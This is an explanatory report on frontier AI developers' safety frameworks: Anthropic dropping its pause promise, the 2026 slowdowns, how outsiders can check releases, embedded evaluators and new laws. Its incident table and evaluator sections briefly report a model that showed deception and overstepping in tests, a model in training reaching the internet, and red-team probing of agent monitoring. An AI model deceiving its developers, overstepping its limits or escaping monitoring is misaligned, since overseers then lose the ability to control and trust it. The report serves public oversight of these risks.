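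The two-developer game supports part of this argument, since the worst outcome for a developer is to test when its rival doesn't. But to show that the public also loses, Anthropic has to assume that its position near the front reduces risk by more than its participation adds. Competing may lead rivals to move faster, and nobody has a good measure of either effect. Any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use the same reasoning. If it matches the pace of a careless rival, it may also lose the caution that was its reason for staying in the race.

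Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends the change partly by arguing that a voluntary pause by one company was never a core aim of these policies. He had hoped the policies would push companies to build protections and give governments tested practices to turn into regulation. He thinks promises to pause unilaterally were never a good idea.

He also thinks such a pause would have backfired in the political climate of early 2026. Anthropic would have looked alarmist, and its competitors would have found it easier to raise money and recruit. He compares the situation to a game in which the player who is ahead can most credibly offer a draw. A company with a good chance of winning may have more influence when it asks everyone to slow down.

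Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future situation. But he doesn't think anyone can specify that situation well enough to promise a pause in advance, because too much depends on politics and on what evidence would persuade people. This is a serious objection to deciding responses in advance, but it applies more to halting development than to adding safeguards, since Anthropic had managed to write a usable rule for ASL-3 safeguards.

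Anthropic could have kept the old policy until it needed the exception. Karnofsky doesn't think that would obviously have been wrong, but he wanted teams to start working towards goals they could reach. Another drawback, according to Williams and Freund, is that a company using such an exception has a reason to argue that its own model adds little to the risk, even when that isn't true.

The new policy doesn't remove this temptation, because Anthropic may still justify going ahead by comparing its risks with those that other companies' models already pose. If it does so when the industry's overall risk is high, it has to publish what it knows about its competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must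 approve the risk report. These requirements make a weak argument easier to spot, but they wouldn't stop a release that both bodies had approved.

Williams and Freund reacted negatively to version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They still think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They worry less about this than other critics do, because they already doubted the company would pause and because the exception had always made the promise conditional. They welcome the effort to match competitors' better protections and the new risk reports, particularly because the reports cover models used inside the company.

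They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or board approval for any release above a certain level of capability. Neither would have been very burdensome or depended on what rivals did. Their main worry about the rest of the industry is that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may drop their own promises to pause without adding anything in return.

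### Whether it had been a commitment

Some critics object that if a company can revise its promise at will, the promise was never a commitment. Schelling made the same point about promises people make to themselves.

The objection is right about the pause, but it doesn't show that the policy had no effect. Karnofsky thought a breakable policy could still be useful, because companies would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had set in public. The same revisable policy led Anthropic to build its ASL-3 protections, which were expensive but affordable. Anthropic didn't keep to the policy when doing so might have meant stopping for years. Embarrassment seems to be a strong enough penalty to make companies keep promises they can afford, but not promises that could stop their work for that long.

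People who had relied on the promise have a separate complaint, which depends on what Anthropic had told them. The public record is mixed. Anthropic called the policy a commitment in its main text but put the exception in a footnote, which few readers would have taken as the most important part. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic gave the impression that its promise was binding and "failed to correct that impression".

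The evidence about private conversations is weaker. One critic recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Others have said people made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He does wish the original policy had sounded less like a unilateral commitment.

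Anthropic publicly reserved the right to amend the policy, so a careful reader could have known that the promise might change. But many readers would have expected changes to the tests and safeguards, not the removal of the pause. Anthropic could have prevented much of the misunderstanding by stating the exception next to the promise, just as prominently.

### Developers slow down anyway

On 12 September 2026, less than seven months after Anthropic dropped its implied promise, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours of its publication, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace. Three days later, *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast Discussed Creating a New* (International Business Times, 2026)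 described private talks between AI companies about a new safety body.

OpenAI slowed some of its work in August and stopped far more after the incident of 20 September. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI later said this pause had hurt its competitive position. It has since asked for common standards, so that companies that take longer to test and secure their models don't lose out to faster ones.

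On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that pre-training will not begin before January, a delay of at least six weeks from the planned November start. Anthropic wanted better security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) than it had at the time. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

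UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes how Anthropic was using the pause. Dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable had moved to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following them. The company had fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems and moved the training of sensitive models to isolated groups of computers. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the delay but not most of it.

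Anthropic also began experimenting with a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, staff may not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though they may use it for safety and security work. The aim is to slow the cycle in which each AI system helps build a stronger successor. Amodei wants the law to make all leading developers wait longer, initially 60 to 90 days, according to the Chinese version of the same article, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*.

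Some people suspect that these calls are self-interested. In 2025 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok is less suspicious, because companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, while the debate about AI is public. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that a slower pace would help the developers' finances, since each new model costs much more than the last. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects the calls for a slowdown, but his company sells the chips that new models need.

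Companies that agree to slow down may also break competition law, because regulators could treat the agreement as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked US lawmakers whether a joint slowdown would be legal. So developers may struggle to reach the better outcome in the two-developer game by agreement, even if they all prefer to test. A government-ordered pause would avoid this problem.

### Rules or events

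The slowdowns of 2026 show that developers can hold back despite competition. They are weaker evidence that developers slow down because a published rule requires it.

| 2026 | What the developer did | What came before it | Did a published rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in | No specific rule |
| August | OpenAI paused Astra work that didn't meet new controls | Tests that couldn't rule out the Critical level | Partly: the framework called for further safeguards during development |
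| September | OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days | A model in training reached the internet | No specific rule |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests that showed deception and overstepping | Partly: safeguards had to be sufficient, but the framework gave no figure |
| November | Anthropic delayed pre-training by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei | No: its policy left the decision to the company |

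Two of the five followed an incident directly. Test results led to the pause in Astra work and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, as this report's two principles would recommend. But the pause came weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and the decision came eight days after the September incident. OpenAI might have read the same results more generously without those incidents, though there is no way to test this.

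The two-developer game suggests why events are so effective. Shipping early gains a developer only 1, whatever its rival does, so any expected cost above 1 makes testing the better choice for both. Suppose that, after a public failure, managers think an early launch has a 20% chance of causing an incident that would cost the company 6 in lawsuits, lost customers and government orders. The expected cost is then 1.2, so each company does better by testing even if its rival ships early, and neither needs to trust or watch the other.

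Every company also learns of an incident at once, unlike a private test result. Managers at a rival can see the lawsuit or shutdown order and revise their own estimates that same week. This may help explain why four competitors could endorse a slower pace in a single day after years of disagreement.

But waiting for an incident means accepting the first harm, and the principles exist mainly to prevent harms too serious for a developer to learn from by experience. The effect may also fade. If managers' estimate of the chance of an incident fell from 20% to 15%, the expected loss would be 0.9, and they would again expect to gain by shipping early.

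When OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, its framework gave staff a category to report and a reason to treat the result as urgent, even though the company hadn't finished writing the response. But in September, OpenAI had no comparable rule for when to stop work across all its most capable models or when to resume, so it had to decide both during the crisis.

Anthropic's delay in November is the best evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company can slow down without having promised to. But it is a mild case. The delay is six weeks, far less than the years he feared under the old policy. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market earlier that month, and its shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on security by January. Under Anthropic's policy,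 the company would also decide for itself whether to extend. An extension could begin to affect the business in the second half of 2027, according to a Yahoo Finance analysis that UA.News cites.

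## Checking from outside whether the rule was kept

Usually the developer itself reports whether it kept its rules. Outsiders can check part of that account against published documents, and more of it if the developer opens its records to an independent evaluator or if a law or court requires it to.

### How to check a release

A reader can judge a release in five steps.

1. Find the version of the framework that was in force on launch day, which may not be the one on the company's website now. Note its thresholds, the safeguards each one requires and who makes the decision.
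2. List the tests in the system card, the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. Note when each test took place, which version of the model the testers had, and whether that version could refuse requests.
3. Compare the safeguards on the released model with those the framework requires.
4. Compare the framework with the version before it. If the company changed a relevant passage in the months before launch, ask whether the model would have satisfied the old wording.
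5. Find out who approved the release, and whether anyone had the power to overrule that person.

The fourth step matters for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released the model with the ASL-3 protections, so the company appears to have kept its rule. But version 2.2 of the policy, then in force, had taken effect only eight days earlier, and it stopped requiring those protections to guard against sophisticated insiders. Opus 4 was the first model to need the protections. Anthropic's reason for the change may be sound, but the policy and its changelog don't show whether the company could have met the earlier standard.

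Comparing versions of a framework can also reveal what a company removed after a launch. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. xAI left the thresholds out of the final framework, which it published that August.

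California's SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But a company could change its rule, launch a model and publish the change afterwards, so the fourth step is worth repeating a month after launch.

Each kind of document has its limits.

| Document | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
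| Framework | What the developer promised and who decides | Whether staff did what it says |
| Changelog and old versions | When a promise changed, and the company's reason | Whether an approaching launch prompted the change |
| System card | The tests and safeguards the developer chose to report | Tests it left out and, often, how it obtained the results |
| Risk report | The developer's argument that the risk is acceptable | Evidence that the developer only summarises |
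| Outside evaluator's report | What someone else found with a given amount of time and access | Anything outside the agreed access |

### Whether the frameworks promise enough to check

If a framework says only that a company "may" delay a release, no release can violate it. Two studies from 2025 examined how much companies commit to in their frameworks.

At SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each framework a score from 0 to 100% on each criterion, with firm promises scoring higher than statements that the company might consider something. The criteria fall under four headings, which count equally towards the total. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others reviewed all 780 scores.

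Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and OpenAI was second with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best promise any of the twelve companies had made on each criterion.

| Heading | Median | Highest score | Score from copying the best promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
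| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column includes only promises that some AI company has already made, and a company that adopted them all would score three times the median. This largely answers the objection developers could raise that it is unfair to hold a young industry to the standards of nuclear power, though the researchers accept that low scores may be natural at this stage.

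The ranking is less reliable than the general picture because it depends on how the headings are weighted. Without the governance heading, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by about 33% to 29%, and G42 would fall from third place to fifth. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

The governance scores matter most to someone checking a release. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead. But seven scored zero for internal audit, which means they didn't promise that anyone independent of the decision would check it. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

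Stelling and colleagues judged what companies wrote, which may differ from what the companies did. For example, xAI had promised to share test results but released Grok 4 without a system card. A company could also earn a good score for having thresholds even if it set them too high. Anthropic's score applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at a single document, OpenAI's framework. They used affordance theory, which studies what an object lets people do and how strongly it pushes them to do it. They sorted passages by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand action by the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. A demand, in this scheme, is something people can't work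 around.

Coggins and colleagues found no requirements in OpenAI's framework. It requests tests in three areas of risk, while the catalogue of AI risks they used for comparison has 24 categories. They also stressed that the chief executive can overrule or bypass the advisory group, and concluded that the framework encourages OpenAI to release models with a "Medium" ability to cause severe harm.

The absence of demands follows largely from how "demand" is defined. A company can ignore any policy it writes for itself, so every voluntary framework would fail this test, however detailed. The conclusion about "Medium" models is also weak. OpenAI dropped that label because it played no part in the company's decisions, and removing a label doesn't encourage a release.

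The point about the chief executive's power is stronger, although one supporting detail was out of date. The study says, citing a 2024 announcement, that Sam Altman, the chief executive, co-leads the board's safety committee. Altman left that committee in September 2024 but was still a director, so he sat on the board that can reverse his decisions.

### What outside testers get

According to the Frontier Model Forum, outside assessments can confirm a developer's results, add independent methods and supply expertise. How well they do this depends on the time and access the developer grants.

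For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI and SecureBio agreed on five business days of testing before release. NPR reports that SecureBio cut back its plans to fit, then got only four days. That is a fifth of the time that the evaluators' own standard says is often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power, since an evaluator that refuses poor terms may get no access.

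Testers also need unfiltered models and the right to publish. METR had an unfiltered version of GPT-5.6 Sol but lacked the right to publish. Anthropic's terms depend on the evaluator, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier.

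Some evaluators review the developer's reasoning as well as the model. METR has done this for several of the reports in which Anthropic argues that its risks are acceptable. For a pilot in 2025, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. One of METR's staff also spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR published the results in March 2026.

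Even a review like this may leave the public with little evidence. METR (2026) assessed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with automated AI research. Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, but the report relied heavily on evidence that outsiders couldn't see, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work, and it didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. A risk report can therefore omit evidence even if it has no blacked-out passages.

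### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted this. Until recently, they often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Tests at that stage come too late to catch incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. They also reveal little about whether a company's monitoring covers all internal use of its models, or how staff respond to a warning.

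Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR's terms at Anthropic differ considerably from Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
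|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Free discussion with approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before talks of substance with anyone else |
| Internal systems | Laptops, office space and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour; no access to Slack |
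| Publishing | Anthropic can't block a report, but can ask METR to remove narrow kinds of information, such as customer data | Public reports, and the right to explain the limits of the work |

Both evaluators can tell the public about the restrictions on their work. METR can say what kind of information Anthropic had it remove and whether it agreed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to do something similar as an essential part of the agreement. These disclosures help readers because a report that finds no problem is reassuring only if they know where the evaluator could look.

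OpenAI's critics say that it has given less than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She values these conversations because employees can tell an evaluator what it has missed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

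The four assessments are also limited in what they cover. As ITPro describes them, Apollo will study whether models covertly work against their developers, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. This work could uncover dangers, but none of the assessors has the stated task of checking a release against the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), by contrast, lists verifying the company's safety commitments among the things that embedded evaluators can do.

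An evaluator with good access may still not be independent. On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter arguing that, at a minimum, evaluators shouldn't be owned or controlled by a frontier company, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition, because it also works with Anthropic to promote the company's AI tools to businesses. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, though the company thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

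METR takes no payment from AI companies or their executives, but it discloses that it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies because they give it free use of their products and access to unreleased models. It also shares a building with some AI company staff, and some of its evaluators have close personal relationships with people who work at AI companies. David Sacks has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and employees. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations, where people with the right skills have often worked together before. Readers can take a conflict of interest into account when it is disclosed, though it still exists.

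### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the serious risks they find. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Meta declined to sign when the code appeared in 2025, so it must show compliance another way. The Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them, and NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law yet required them.

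California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks but doesn't require any particular tests. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state.

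| 2026 | Testing before release | Following the developer's own rule | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | The Act requires evaluation | Signatories must adopt a framework and put it into practice | Mainly the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | No set tests, but a published summary of the developer's assessments | Required | The public |
| US executive order of June | Voluntary government access | Not covered | The government |
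| White House accord of September | A voluntary promise to monitor capabilities | An outside auditor checks the company's internal controls | The auditor and a board committee |

SB 53 partly addresses the concern Coggins and colleagues raised before the law took effect, because a company can now be fined for breaking a promise. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with what leading developers raise. Stelling and colleagues add that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law may also discourage precise promises, since a company that promises an exact amount of testing is easier to fine than one that promises "sufficient" testing.

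Other laws may apply when a company misleads the public about safety. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced the state's suit against OpenAI, which alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit is based on public nuisance and a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the alleged practices. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company also points to the technical and independent reports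 it has published since the break-in.

If the case goes ahead, the state could demand internal records that aren't in any framework or system card. Those records would allow a more thorough check than any reader can make, but it would come long after the decisions in question.

### What governments see before release

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration finished a framework for the tests by its 1 August deadline but wouldn't disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished in September, and no public version appears to have followed.

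CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even say who took part. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". So the public knows that a review took place, but not what the government tested or whether it objected to anything. The arrangement may still make models safer, since officials can warn a developer in private, but outsiders can check almost nothing.

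Six companies signed an accord with Trump on 29 September, promising to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour and to give an internal team the power to carry out the companies' own controls. An outside auditor will assess both, and an independent board committee will oversee the work. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the accord's flexibility and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks its public promise. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, is more doubtful, because companies made similar voluntary pledges in 2023 and their safeguards still failed in 2026.

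The US government has little capacity to check for itself. Its testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of $10 million a year. In November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politics influence the findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more attention and money.

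The UK's AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget. It too relies on developers' cooperation, because no British law requires them to submit their models. But it does publish some of its results, so outsiders could compare its findings on Astra with OpenAI's.
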